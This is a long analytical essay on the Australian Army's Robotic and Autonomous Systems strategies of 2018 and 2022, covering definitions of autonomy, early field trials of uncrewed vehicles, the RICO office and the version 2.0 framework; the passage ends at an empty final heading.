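# The Australian Army's Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy, 2018 and 2022

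## The 2018 strategy and the thinking behind it

The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2018) is a short policy document on how the Army hopes to use robots, uncrewed vehicles and artificial intelligence (AI) alongside its soldiers. Future Land Warfare Branch, part of Army Headquarters, issued it under Lieutenant General Rick Burr, then Chief of Army. The cover is dated October 2018, but the title page and Burr's foreword are dated December 2018. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022. "Robotic and autonomous systems", or RAS, is the Army's term for software, AI and robots that carry out tasks as people direct, from remote control to full autonomy.

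Lieutenant Colonel Robin Smith wrote the strategy. He is a logistician who served for more than 30 years in the British Army before moving to the Australian Army (Cox, 2020, *An Interview with Robin Smith*). Smith told the trade magazine Australian Defence and Business Review that the work grew out of Army Innovation Day in 2017, because senior officers could see the technology spreading in civilian and military life (*The Australian Army Pursues Un-crewed Armored Vehicles*, 2020). He deliberately left out a list of machines to buy. Naming them would have been "too prescriptive", he said, and the idea was "to take people on the journey". The strategy is therefore best read as an attempt to persuade the Army rather than as a plan.

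The Army wanted robotic and autonomous systems mostly for mass, the military word for having enough soldiers, vehicles and firepower in one place to matter. It described itself as relatively modest in size and argued that machines could add combat power without more people. It also feared that its technological edge was shrinking, since cheap and widely available technology helps poorly equipped opponents catch up. It therefore looked for an edge in combining robotic and autonomous systems on a large scale, together with better training and faster decisions.

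Much of this reasoning came from another Australian officer, Major General Mick Ryan. In *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (2018), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, Ryan called it a near certainty that ground forces would employ tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century. Six of the strategy's seventeen footnotes cite that study. Ryan had tried out the argument earlier in *Building a Future* (2017), an essay for The Strategy Bridge. He suggested there that robots and AI could give countries with small, elderly or declining populations far more military weight than they traditionally had, though he conceded that this was speculative. In a second essay there, *Integrating Humans and Machines*, he described building mass as an enduring problem for "small militaries". The Army quoted a later version of the sentence that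 said "ground forces" instead, but the older wording better explains why an army of Australia's size took an interest.

All of this was forecast. The Army's main field trials came afterwards, from 2019.

### What the Army meant by autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the machine from a distance. The Army defined autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. The wording comes from Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who wrote the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume.

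The Army was wary of calling a whole vehicle "autonomous", and Scharre's chapter explains why. People use the word to describe how far a human supervises the machine, how sophisticated its decision-making is, and which task it performs, and these vary independently. A landmine and a toaster both work without supervision and use very simple switches, but the landmine kills people. A self-driving car finds its own way, but a person still picks the destination. Scharre therefore preferred to speak of autonomous functions. The Army reached much the same position, advising readers to ask how much human input a system needs, how much discretion it has and which part of it is automated. If an armoured vehicle drives itself while a soldier aims and fires its gun by remote control, only its driving is autonomous.

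The phrases about a human and "the loop" describe only how a machine is supervised. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human "on the loop", it runs by itself while somebody watches and can intervene. If nobody can intervene, the human is what Scharre called "out of the loop" and the Army called "off the loop".

The Army also drew on the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018), which defines autonomy more narrowly. It expands RAS as "remote and automated systems" and reserves "autonomous" for a system that can understand a commander's broader intent and choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. A household thermostat meets Scharre's definition but not the British one. The Army took the wider definition, which let it put a bomb-disposal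 robot and a program that orders spare parts under one heading. That was convenient for starting a conversation, but it makes any general claim about what "RAS" can do hard to test.

Human-machine teaming, the strategy's other central idea, means that soldiers and machines work as one unit and divide the tasks between them. Scharre and the British officials both supported it with an example from chess. In a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs running three computers beat grandmasters who had strong machines of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' better way of working with their computers. The argument rested on the judgement that machines at the time were fast and precise at narrow tasks but failed badly outside them, so people had to handle ambiguity and context. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote that its note's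 assumptions would no longer be valid if machines approached general intelligence, a condition the Army left out when it borrowed the reasoning.

### Five aims

The Army's first aim was to maximise soldiers' performance by lightening their loads and sorting information before it reached them. One proposal was a small ground vehicle with a charging dock, which could carry packs on one mission and a mortar or an anti-tank weapon on another. Other options were exoskeletons and a "guardian angel" drone to warn each soldier of threats. Ryan's essays had also discussed brain implants, but the Army did not adopt that idea.

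Robots can add to a soldier's mental load as well as reduce it. Ryan acknowledged this in Defense One's *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), noting that an infantry soldier might have to look after several air and ground vehicles while also fighting as part of a human team. In British trials in 2016, described by the UK Ministry of Defence, operators could manage up to four or five systems as long as none needed concentrated attention, but flying a single drone through complex terrain under threat took an operator's full attention. A remote-controlled carrier therefore lightens one soldier's physical load but needs another soldier to control it, and it provides the promised relief only when it can operate largely on its own.

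The second aim was better decision-making. The Army imagined software that would combine feeds from many sensors, including facial recognition and other biometric data, into one shared picture of the battlefield and then recommend what to do. Smith told Cox that a brigade headquarters might spend 60 per cent of its staff effort finding out what is going on. If software did part of that work, headquarters could become smaller and more mobile, and so harder to destroy. The Army cited the British concept note for this argument.

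The 2018 strategy depends on networks that an enemy will try to jam. The Army expected autonomous systems to reduce the demand on networks eventually but admitted that they would probably increase it at first. British officials had also seen a danger that software might filter information so heavily that only one option looks rational, leaving the officer who approves it with only the illusion of having decided. The Army did not take up this concern.

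The third aim, generating mass through human-machine teaming, mattered most for a small force. The strategy's example is an uncrewed "wingman", on the ground or in the air, that accompanies a crewed vehicle or aircraft. An operator would control it remotely at first, and autonomy would come later. Smith told Cox that about a third of the force in an infantry attack provides covering fire while the rest assault, so if two soldiers and four armed robots could provide that fire, more soldiers could join the assault. The Army also thought that swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, might eventually replace artillery and mortar fire.

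This was somewhat optimistic. The UK Ministry of Defence cited trials in which operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones, but only when the swarm behaved as a single entity from the operator's point of view. Two years after the strategy appeared, Smith told Australian Defence and Business Review that swarming was still immensely challenging. The Army conceded in a footnote that more machines would mean more maintenance, supply and bandwidth, at least initially. Some of the people whom robots release from the front line may therefore be needed in support roles.

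The fourth aim, protecting the force, is easier to justify. Clearing a path through a minefield or another obstacle under fire is among the most dangerous jobs in an army, and the strategy proposed using remote-controlled or autonomous machines to do it. The Army thought that in the short term it could convert existing vehicles to be optionally crewed, meaning that a crew inside, a remote operator or the vehicle's own software could drive them. This aim also covers defence against enemy drones and swarms. The Army expected that threat to grow and noted that adversaries might exploit any limits Australia placed on its own use of the technology.

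Efficiency, the last of the five, has the longest list of ideas, perhaps because a logistician wrote it. Driverless trucks could follow a lead vehicle in convoy. Mechanics could use sensors to predict breakdowns and repair vehicles before they fail. Uncrewed vehicles could run between scattered, possibly unstaffed supply stores, and units would receive what they were about to need instead of holding large stockpiles. Much of this is ordinary commercial logistics applied to the battlefield, so it is probably more attainable than a drone swarm, though less striking.

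### From adding technology to replacing vehicles

The Army expected to adopt robotic and autonomous systems gradually. It would begin by enhancing equipment already in service, fitting new technology where it could and experimenting to learn what was worth having. Next it would augment the force with systems for particular purposes, and optionally crewed vehicles would become available. In the longer term it would replace whole types of equipment as they wore out, and autonomous platforms would take over from crewed ones "in a number of roles".

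That last step changes what a military vehicle looks like. Designers of crewed vehicles devote a lot of weight and space to protecting the people inside, while a machine without a crew can take whatever shape its job requires. The Army also wanted its experiments to inform future versions of the Integrated Investment Program, the government's ten-year spending plan for military capability, including decisions to retire older platforms.

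British officials had proposed a similar sequence, in which machines first augment existing forces, then work in parallel with them, then supersede some of them. Their precedent was the aircraft between the world wars. Navies spent heavily on better battleships and gained only incremental improvements, while aircraft went from scouting for the battleships to operating beside them and finally to sinking them. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that expensive platforms may become liabilities that a cheap weapon can destroy. In the Australian version, machines replace equipment only when it reaches the end of its life and the technology is trusted, so the Army did not have to say which current vehicles might become obsolete sooner.

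In the 2018 strategy, the Army wrote that full autonomy "may not always be the optimal solution" given the range of tasks and environments in which it operates, and called for research into the right level of autonomy for each platform. It expected people to remain central to decision-making even in the long term.

### Trust and the "black box"

Each stage of this path depends on trust, and the Army was fairly specific about what would earn it. Users must be confident that a machine will work as intended and not behave unexpectedly. It must cope with jamming and crowded airwaves. If it loses the network and no human has back-up controls, it must be able to carry on or shut down. This standard is demanding because the machine most needs to act for itself when nobody can correct it.

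Smith thought that getting people to trust the machines would be just as hard. He told Cox that people tolerate almost no failure from machines, and compared the handful of deaths that driverless cars had caused worldwide with the roughly 1,200 people who die on Australian roads in a year. Armies have another reason to be cautious, because soldiers learn to rely on what has already worked in combat.

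The Army argued that because the Commonwealth (the Australian state) remains responsible for what the Army's machines do, the Army must understand the design of the AI inside them. It said this may require Australian-derived AI rather than a "black box", a product whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. In support, it quoted the British warning that buying parts of platforms from foreign suppliers would become increasingly risky.

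The argument is sound but incomplete. The Army left out an alternative that the UK Ministry of Defence had named in the same paragraph. A country can either build an industrial and research base at home or become capable of checking foreign components against clear standards. The second course may be more realistic for a country that buys much of its equipment abroad. Home-grown AI would also solve only part of the problem. Local development deals with the risk that a supplier will keep its design secret. But many advanced AI techniques are opaque in themselves, as the British note also observed, and provide no explanation for a particular decision, so an Australian developer would face the same difficulty.

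### Law, ethics and what the Army put off

The strategy's firmest commitment is that all weapons the Army develops and deploys, including RAS, will comply with Australia's obligations under international law. Every proposed new weapon will go through an Article 36 review, named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that obliges a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. The Army also undertook to follow the United Nations discussions on lethal autonomous weapons and noted that these weapons had no agreed definition.

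Scharre argued that no rule of war forbids autonomous weapons as such, and that a weapon is lawful in any situation where it can meet the existing principles. A review of this kind does not settle whether soldiers should hand over the decision to attack a particular target, which he saw as mainly a matter of command responsibility and military ethics. The 2018 strategy is vague on that question. It describes future swarms that identify a target, track it, confuse its defences and strike it, but the passage does not specify who approves the strike. The British note, by contrast, repeated a government position that the UK did not operate lethal autonomous weapons systems and did not plan to develop them. Smith went further in an interview with Cox than he had in the strategy, though his remarks were not binding. He said he could not see Australia accepting a machine that made lethal decisions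 on its own, and that the Army would not deploy autonomous weapons it could not test and prove as it does its normal ones.

The Army acknowledged the debate over whether governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own people were at risk, but wrote that the strategy "does not seek to address these issues". An army can fairly reply that the decision to go to war belongs to the government. Still, two of the writers it relied on most had raised the matter. Scharre warned against the seductive illusion of quick, easy wars, and Ryan's Defense One article listed the "barrier for entry" to conflict among the strategic challenges that democracies would have to deal with alongside the technology.

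The strategy left other hard questions to a later implementation plan: rules of engagement, the criteria for testing autonomous systems, and who is responsible when one fails. The Army explained that some of these needed a higher security classification than a public document allowed. That is plausible, but it left the public text without the standards on which its whole argument about trust depends. The strategy suggested only that the Army might need a coordinating role, with a budget for promising technology, to carry the work forward. In March 2020 the Army created the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Implementation and Coordination Office (RICO) to fill that role.

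## The first trials and the office set up to run them, 2019 to mid-2022

RICO inherited experiments that the Army had already begun. In 2019, while Smith was still a staff officer in Future Land Warfare Branch, the Army ran four activities with robots. He told Cox that their purpose was to start a conversation about what might be possible, so they should not be judged as tests of whether the machines were good enough to buy.

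### The four activities of 2019

The first machine was a six-wheeled electric carrier, the Mission Adaptable Platform System (MAPS) Mule, from the Queensland company Praesidium Global. The Army sought it through Army Innovation Day in 2016 and signed the contract in 2017, before the strategy existed. In mid-2019, after workshops to develop procedures, the 9th Force Support Battalion and the 2nd General Health Battalion took six Mules on Exercise Talisman Sabre and steered them with game controllers.

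People were sceptical at first because the Mule looked small. Smith put its load at about 750 kilograms, which is little to a logistician but a lot to an infantry soldier. The fuel specialists were happy to use it as a "powered wheelbarrow" for pipes, pumps and sandbags, because learning to steer one is quicker than getting a licence for an Army four-wheel-drive. Australian Defence and Business Review gave the load as 850 kilograms and wrote that a Mule could shuttle sandbags by itself in place of up to a dozen soldiers. Smith described the Mules as remote-controlled, so the sandbag claim probably describes what a Mule could do, not what one did on the exercise.

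One lesson was that a vehicle that runs only on batteries needs somewhere to recharge in the field. An onboard generator would solve that, but it would need fuel and produce heat and noise. Smith also said the Mule had trouble braking under load. Infantry and engineers from the 7th Brigade tried it again in November 2019.

Deakin University's work on driverless trucks went further towards autonomy. By the end of 2019, two of the Army's medium trucks could follow a lead vehicle and steer around obstacles, but they could not plan their own route. Smith gave the hypothetical example of a convoy from Adelaide to Darwin with two drivers instead of eighteen or twenty.

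Saeid Nahavandi, who led the Deakin project, said in *Re-imagining the future* (2021), an Army News article, that operational use could be only months away. His system could then control four following vehicles, and he thought that adapting it to heavy rain, snow and dust might take another year. His team had also experimented with switching off some sensors so that the trucks would not treat leaves and small branches as obstacles. His estimate was too optimistic, at least for public roads. The following year, *Army Quantum Technology Roadmap* (Doherty, 2022), by a RICO officer, still listed road trials and regulation in Victoria and New South Wales as current work.

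The Army also bought two four-legged robots from the American company Ghost Robotics and named them Horrie and Kuga, after Australian army dogs. It wanted to know whether legs would help in towns, where many tracked robots can't climb the stairs. By the end of 2019 it had software that let the robots climb stairs, but a soldier still had to steer them and they were easy to push over. Smith asked whether a real dog would suit some of the tasks better.

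For the remaining activity, BAE Systems Australia, the local arm of the British arms manufacturer, converted two M113s, tracked armoured personnel carriers of Vietnam War-era design, to run with or without a crew. Its engineers added sensors, a datalink, a second braking system and actuators to work the throttle, brakes and gears. An onboard computer developed in Australia controlled them. Without a crew, the vehicles could take commands from a remote operator, follow a leader or travel between GPS waypoints.

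On 31 October 2019 the Army showed the two M113 carriers to the Chief of Army and his advisory committee at Majura, outside Canberra. The carriers drove to a suspected enemy position and unloaded the robot dogs, which checked that it was clear. Soldiers then arrived in crewed vehicles, searched the position and found a casualty. One of the M113s took the casualty back to a collection point by itself.

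BAE Systems (2019) called the vehicles "fully autonomous". Smith called them "less autonomous than we'd wish", because their collision avoidance was limited and they relied on an operator to get them where they needed to go. His account is more believable, since he was the customer and had less reason to oversell them. "Fully autonomous" describes at most part of the driving, and people made every decision about where to go and why.

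Smith argued that remote operation would free two seats, so a section could put eight soldiers into an assault instead of six. He called this 25 per cent more combat power, but going from six to eight is an increase of a third. Both figures leave out whoever operates the vehicle remotely. Smith said that an M113 without a crew might not be realistic in a conflict, and that he was using it to show senior officers a different way of fighting.

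### A small office with a wide remit

The Army created RICO in March 2020 to build on these activities. According to Defence Connect's *Army sets up RICO office for robotic and autonomous systems*, the office sat within Future Land Warfare Branch, part of the Army's Land Capability Division. Smith, by then a colonel, became its director. Shephard's *Australian Army creates new office to manage disruptive technology* put the office's initial annual budget at A$5 million.

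According to Palmer's (2021) summary for RICO in *The Cove Brief*, the government's 2020 Force Structure Plan called for a coordination office and a fleet of uncrewed systems up to the size of a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers. RICO's A$5 million a year could pay for experiments, but not for equipping a brigade.

In August 2020 ministers announced A$12.2 million in contracts over three years (Australian Department of Defence, *Morrison Government boosts investment in Army's autonomous vehicle fleet*, 2020). BAE received A$7.7 million for more M113s, Deakin received A$3.5 million for the trucks, and EPE received A$897,000 for small wheeled reconnaissance robots. The remaining A$135,000 went to QinetiQ to model the value of a hybrid-electric version of the Bushmaster, the Army's armoured troop carrier.

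The robotics budget included a hybrid troop carrier because RICO's remit also covered power and energy. Robots and their electronics need a lot of both, often far from mains electricity, and the Mule had shown why power mattered. Palmer estimated that a hybrid Bushmaster could travel 200 to 300 kilometres and keep its electronics running silently for 24 to 36 hours. RICO unveiled a prototype in August 2022.

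RICO also moved further from robotics by funding work on quantum technology. In 2021 RICO asked researchers and companies to show how quantum computers might plan deliveries by future autonomous vehicles, how quantum sensors might find tunnels, and how to disrupt an enemy's quantum communications. Seven teams shared more than A$350,000 for demonstrations, and the Army then awarded over A$1.4 million in follow-on contracts. This was a substantial commitment for an office that started with A$5 million a year, and Doherty's own slides showed a low readiness rating for the technology.

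### From two M113s to twenty

The M113s became RICO's largest experiment. BAE converted two more early in 2020, and the August contract added sixteen. The company planned to convert three of those at its own plant in South Australia and the rest at the Army's logistics facility at Bandiana, Victoria, so that Army technicians would learn the work. Defense.info's *Australian Army Acquires Autonomous Technology Ground Vehicles* reported in January 2022 that the Army had all twenty. Palmer planned to experiment with them for two years to study, among other things, how many vehicles one person could operate and how to make a safety case for them.

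Four of them had already gone to Exercise Koolendong, a live-fire exercise with US Marines in the Northern Territory in August 2021. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *BAE Systems delivers 20 M113 AS4 Optionally Crewed Combat Vehicles*, which reads as a company announcement, described the trial as a success in harsh conditions. The Australian Army's *ADF & USMC conclude Exercise Koolendong, the biggest yet* (2021) suggested only that such vehicles "may one day" add to the force and help to evacuate casualties. Neither account shows how well the vehicles worked, because neither gives the distance they drove, how often they broke down or how often a person had to take over. Remote firing of the carriers' weapons, which Smith had wanted from the start, came only in a later demonstration that EX2 described.

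The M113s also served as shared test vehicles for the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre. The government announced the centre in 2017 to bring companies, universities and government scientists together to work on reliable autonomous systems. BAE was a founding member and led the land work. Glenn Logan, a BAE engineering director, told Australian Defence and Business Review that the centre's members wanted one realistic vehicle on which they could all test their sensors and software, instead of each building its own. BAE proposed the M113 because it knew the vehicle well and plenty were in good repair.

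The centre's main contribution was an attempt to move beyond remote control and waypoints. In BAE Systems' *Trusted Autonomy* (2021), the company's lead autonomy engineer described an operator who sets only a goal, such as moving supplies forward. Software picks a vehicle and a route, accounting for terrain and known threats, and shows the operator a plan to approve. If it detects a new threat on the way, it replans. He said this would need "a significant leap" in the underlying technology. That is hard to reconcile with the company's description of the same vehicles two years earlier as fully autonomous.

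TAGVIEW (Trusted Autonomous Ground Vehicles in Electronic Warfare) was the centre's version of this idea. The centre led the project, working with BAE, the universities of Melbourne and Adelaide, and government scientists. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *BAE and TAS pass milestone for uncrewed vehicles*, the team installed the system on several M113s and tried it on relocation, supply and search missions. In Defence Industry Europe's *BAE Systems*, Lieutenant Colonel Rachael Ayoub of RICO called the demonstration successful and stressed that a human remained in the loop. Everyone who vouched for TAGVIEW in these reports had helped make or commission it, so the result should be treated as no more than a promising demonstration.

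### Robots in soldiers' hands

RICO's most useful trial may have been one of small, remotely guided ground robots. In November 2021, three combat engineer regiments spent four weeks testing them during ordinary training (Australian Department of Defence, 2021). The engineers sent the robots into culverts, tunnels and thick vegetation, where drones work poorly, and used them for reconnaissance and deception. The trial compared the robots with existing ways of scouting, and produced a list of possible uses and advice on skills and staffing for later purchases. Defence did not publish the outcome of the comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether the robots were better than what the engineers already had.

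The Army does run stricter tests. In the same year, its independent Land Test and Evaluation Agency assessed the new Boxer reconnaissance vehicle in exercises near Townsville, against soldiers playing an active enemy. User surveys, test cards and expert observers recorded each test, and formal reports would inform the decision to declare the vehicle ready for initial use (Australian Department of Defence, 2021). The comparison is a little unfair to RICO, because the Army was already bringing the Boxer into service while RICO was still looking for ideas, but it shows the kind of evidence the robot trials lacked. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Experimentation (RICO Update)* mentioned that experimenters had measured operators' feedback on different controls, but gave no figures.

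In May 2022 two soldiers at Majura steered a Ghost Robotics quadruped with their brain signals, using equipment from the University of Technology Sydney. An augmented-reality lens showed six white squares, each flickering at a different rate and representing a fixed destination. When a soldier concentrated on a square, a sensor at the back of his head picked up the matching signal and software turned it into a command. One of the soldiers had trained for eight two-hour sessions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Brain waves control robot dog's moves* (2022). A researcher told ASME's *AI Helps Soldiers Bark Orders Telepathically to Robot Dogs* that the system was 94 per cent accurate, one of the few performance figures from these trials. If that is the share of commands it read correctly, it misread about one in seventeen. The method frees a soldier's hands for a weapon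 but takes up his eyes and concentration, which he also needs in a fight.

The more dramatic figures from these years are projections. Palmer compared an existing artillery unit with one built around autonomous howitzers. The autonomous unit would need 18 people instead of 62, triple the rate of fire to nine rounds a minute, and be ready to fire in under thirty seconds instead of about five minutes. The Army had no such howitzers to test. Palmer also suggested that 12 people could move the containers that a transport troop of 30 moves now.

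RICO found many of its partners at the Army Robotics Expo, where companies and universities showed their machines to senior officers. More than 55 Australian businesses attended the first expo, in Brisbane in April 2021. The second, in Adelaide in August 2022, had 60 exhibitors, and the Australian Department of Defence (2022) counted more than 15 contracts with industry between the two events. At the second expo, Palmer said that the Army sometimes did not know what question to ask until a company came with an answer. This approach can help an army find new technology, but it can also leave it with a collection of gadgets. Palmer added that RICO was only "beginning to explore" getting some of the technology into the field.

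### Did soldiers' choices matter more than the machines?

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, argued that the success of human-machine teaming would depend on both what the machines could do and how soldiers chose to use them. The Army Research Centre funded the study and published it as Army Occasional Paper No. 7. The researchers interviewed 17 serving officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert, mostly in the second half of 2020. They deliberately included people from both headquarters and field units. A sample this small can show the range of opinion in an officer corps, but not how common each opinion is.

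Australian doctrine favours mission command, in which a commander sets the objective and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it. Several officers said that digital systems had helped senior commanders to watch and interfere from a distance, although in theory better information should make it easier to delegate. Headquarters had also grown as staff were added to process the extra data, the opposite of what Smith hoped software would achieve. On one regular exercise, the forward part of a brigade headquarters shrank from about 250 people to 75, but mainly because staff moved to the rear and worked over a network, which an enemy can attack.

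Trust was an equally difficult problem. Neads and colleagues found that people judge a machine by whether it is reliable, predictable and useful. During a British exercise, a digital map showed some friendly units in the wrong place because its data was out of date. The staff began checking every position by radio and eventually went back to paper. On Talisman Sabre in 2017, an Australian brigade commander believed in his new digital system, but his staff worked the old way and used the system mainly to make slides for him. Neads and colleagues also warned of the opposite mistake, in which officers defer to a machine because it is usually right, or because they fear having to explain in court why they overruled it.

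The underlying question was one of identity. The officers described an army that prizes close combat on foot. Robots are attractive mainly because they can take people out of the most dangerous jobs, but this also threatens the jobs that soldiers value most. The researchers noticed that even Smith's case for the M113 rested on getting more infantry into the assault. They thought the Army might still accept robots that clearly made it better at fighting, because it also prizes effectiveness.

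The trials support part of the argument. Soldiers found uses that the Mule's size had not suggested, and the same load was trivial to one trade and valuable to another. But at this stage the technology was probably the tighter constraint. Soldiers' goodwill could not keep a quadruped on its feet or give the first M113s better collision avoidance, and their choices mattered mostly within the narrow range of things the machines could already do.

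The trials were a much weaker test of what the study found about command and trust. A soldier with a game controller has to trust the brakes and the radio link, but not the machine's judgement, because the soldier makes almost all the decisions. The operators were also mostly not the majors and generals whom Neads and colleagues had interviewed. A proper test would give a unit software that plans for itself during a busy exercise, and record whether the soldiers kept using it after its first serious mistake. In 2022 RICO was issuing small robots to engineer and infantry units, which let soldiers use the machines for longer, but the ones the engineers had tried the year before still needed a person to guide them.

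## What version 2.0 changed in August 2022

In August 2022, the Army replaced its first strategy with the *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022). Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, by then Chief of Army, wrote in the foreword that the first version had led to "rapid acceleration in both knowledge and demand". Version 2.0 keeps all five aims from 2018 and repeats many passages almost word for word. Most of the new material concerns how to get machines into service, which the first version had left vague.

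### Why the Army revised it

Defence policy had changed since 2018. The Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* said that Australia's strategic environment had deteriorated faster than the government expected in 2016. Defence planners also stopped assuming that they would have ten years' warning of a major conflict. The Army concluded that it had to work quickly.

In November 2020 the Australian Defence Force (ADF), which combines the Army, Navy and Air Force, approved a joint concept for the technology. Its lead author was Squadron Leader Robert Vine of the Air Force. In *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Vine (2020) argued that Defence could move from a few large, expensive platforms to many small, cheap ones, so that losing one would matter less. He assumed each small machine would do only one job, so Defence would need far more of them, along with factories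 able to replace losses. He acknowledged that Australia's manufacturing base was modest by regional standards.

The Army described version 2.0 as "nested" under this joint concept. The Army's 2018 strategy probably influenced the concept too, since Vine's four expected gains (efficiency, mass, better decisions and less risk to personnel) match four of the strategy's five aims. In an endnote, the Army called the remaining aim, soldier performance, its own addition to the ADF's list, although that aim came first on the Army's list two years before the ADF wrote one.

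The joint concept covers enemy machines at length. Vine proposed blinding or deceiving their sensors, attacking their control systems, corrupting their data and, failing that, destroying them. In 2018 the Army wanted defences against drones and swarms. Version 2.0 added "adversarial AI", techniques that disrupt an opponent's software or spoil its predictions, and warned that an enemy could exploit Australian systems too.

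### The A$7–11 billion

The Army also wrote that the government's 2020 plan for the armed forces allocated "A$7-11b for brigades with uncrewed platforms within the next decade".

The amount is right, but the rest of the claim overstates the plan. A chart of land investments in the Department of Defence's *2020 Force Structure Plan* lists A$7.4–11.1 billion for "Future Autonomous Vehicles". The chart's forecasts cover two decades, to 2039–40, and the paragraph announcing the fleet gives no dates. That paragraph also describes one fleet "up to a brigade in size", which the Army changed to several brigades.

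The figure covers only the purchase of the vehicles, not their upkeep, and includes forecast inflation. The Department of Defence called all such numbers point-in-time estimates that it would regularly adjust. On the same chart, it set aside A$18.1–27.1 billion, almost two and a half times as much, for crewed infantry fighting vehicles to replace the M113. The government had serious plans for uncrewed vehicles in 2020, but they were smaller and less certain than the Army's summary suggests.

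### Four levels of autonomy

In 2018 the Army loosely described a spectrum from remote control to full autonomy. Version 2.0 divides that spectrum into four levels, which the Army took from the ADF concept. The examples below are Vine's.

| Level | The person's role | The machine's role | Vine's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Controls everything | Depends on the person; turns the wheel or brakes on command | Bomb-disposal robot |
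| Automatic | Monitors and intervenes ("in the loop") | Operates itself; completes pre-programmed actions | Air defence system in a self-defence mode |
| Autonomic | Supervises the task ("on the loop") | Manages itself; interprets information to achieve single tasks | Software that tags faces in photographs |
| Autonomous | Collaborates with the machine and relies on it ("starts the loop") | Governs itself; plans several tasks to reach a goal | Perhaps none in 2020; the game-playing program AlphaZero came closest |

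For example, at the lowest level a soldier steers a supply truck by radio. An automatic truck follows a programmed route. An autonomic truck is told to drive to a certain depot and finds its own way around a flooded crossing. An autonomous truck is given only the goal of keeping a company supplied, and works out when to leave and which depot to use. On this scale, the M113s that BAE Systems called "fully autonomous" in 2019 were mostly automatic, because they drove between set waypoints.

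The Army also set a strict test for calling a whole vehicle autonomous. All of its sub-systems must be autonomous, and so must the software that supervises them. A car that parks itself does not qualify unless it also decides when to park.

The table is easier to use than Vine's original, but it loses an important distinction. Vine used separate scales for how a machine makes decisions and how closely a person supervises it. The Army merged them, so each level of machine has a single human role, and a landmine, which is simple but unsupervised, does not fit any level in the table. The label "monitor-intervene" also fits badly with "in the loop", which normally means that the machine waits for a person.

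Someone who saw only the Army's table might wrongly conclude that a weapon with more advanced software must have less supervision. Vine described an imaginary aircraft that chooses its own position during a mission while a person supervises take-off and landing. A human must approve each attack, and the aircraft does not fire if the radio link fails. In his scheme, the commander decides how much control each function needs, given the mission and the risk.

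### Enhance, Augment, Replace

In 2018, the Australian Army used the verbs "enhance", "augment" and "replace" to describe a path over time. In version 2.0, it turned them into a framework for deciding what to do with any piece of equipment. Enhancing changes how a platform does its job, augmenting changes what it can do, and replacing changes what it is.

The Army could enhance an M113, for example, by converting it so that a soldier can drive it remotely, though the vehicle would still do the same job. This is fairly cheap, as the Australian Department of Defence's A$7.7 million contract for sixteen conversions comes to about A$480,000 each, and those vehicles could do more than accept remote commands. The Army expected such changes to have little effect on wider operations because they add no new function. This is doubtful, because somebody has to operate the vehicle from a distance and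 the unit has to protect a radio link that it did not need before.

Next, the Army could augment the carrier with software that drives it. The vehicle could then guard a flank, act as a decoy or go back for supplies, with or without a crew, while its soldiers do something else. The Army expected this to become the main use of the technology in the medium to long term, because it adds new functions to proven vehicles without major changes to the force. It also argued that optionally crewed vehicles could add mass quickly without advanced autonomy, a more modest approach than the swarms it had emphasised in 2018.

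When the carrier wears out, the Army could replace it with a vehicle that has no seats, hatches or armour for a crew, which could make it smaller and perhaps cheaper. Vine imagined an armoured vehicle that would position itself in relation to nearby soldiers and vehicles, follow hand signals, and allow itself to be destroyed to save people. A vehicle like this needs much better software. The Army would also have to work out how to repair it and how to recover it from the battlefield, because nobody could climb in and drive it if both the software and the radio failed.

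The 2018 path ended with replacement, but in version 2.0 the Army wrote that replacement "is not the final goal" and that enhancing or augmenting would often work better. This makes sense for the M113 carrier, because its infantry passengers need armour and space whether or not anyone is driving. Removing the driver saves little of either, so an uncrewed design is mainly useful when the new vehicle has a different job, such as carrying a weapon or scouting ahead.

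### From RICO to the units

The Army organised the work into seven lines of effort. Two concern the technology: guiding research, and building and testing prototypes. Two concern RICO's partners: reducing duplicated work across Defence, and building ties with companies, universities and allies. The other three are developing Australian skills and industry, fitting the machines into the design of the future Army, and helping to shape policy and law. The Army called these objectives "perpetual" and gave them no end state, which may suit a fast-moving technology but leaves no way to tell whether the Army is behind schedule.

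The Army carries out the strategy through a project called LAND 135. Most Army projects buy equipment for units to use, but this one mainly produces knowledge. The Army buys less mature systems that represent what it might want later, and experiments with them to find out what they are good for, what users need and how safe they are.

This knowledge is meant to pass through three groups. RICO and its parent branch explore and test the technology, then give their findings to the capability programs, the offices that plan and buy equipment such as vehicles and artillery. Those offices turn the findings into detailed requirements, work out the training and support, and buy the equipment through the Integrated Investment Program. Units that receive the machines refine their own tactics and report new needs back up the chain.

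With the M113, for example, RICO might find that one soldier can safely control two carriers but not three. The vehicle program would use that finding to decide how many operators and radios to buy. A battalion might then discover that the operator needs a second soldier as a guard, which would change the numbers.

If a technology moves too fast for this process, RICO can recommend a quicker purchase, including delivery straight to units. The ordinary process is logical, and it addresses the risk that trials produce only a collection of gadgets. Its weak point is the handover from RICO to the programs, because the Army did not specify how much evidence RICO needs before passing on a finding, or whether a program must act on it. Managers with a fixed budget and a crewed vehicle already on order have good reasons to ignore findings that conflict with their plans.

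### Trust without a measure

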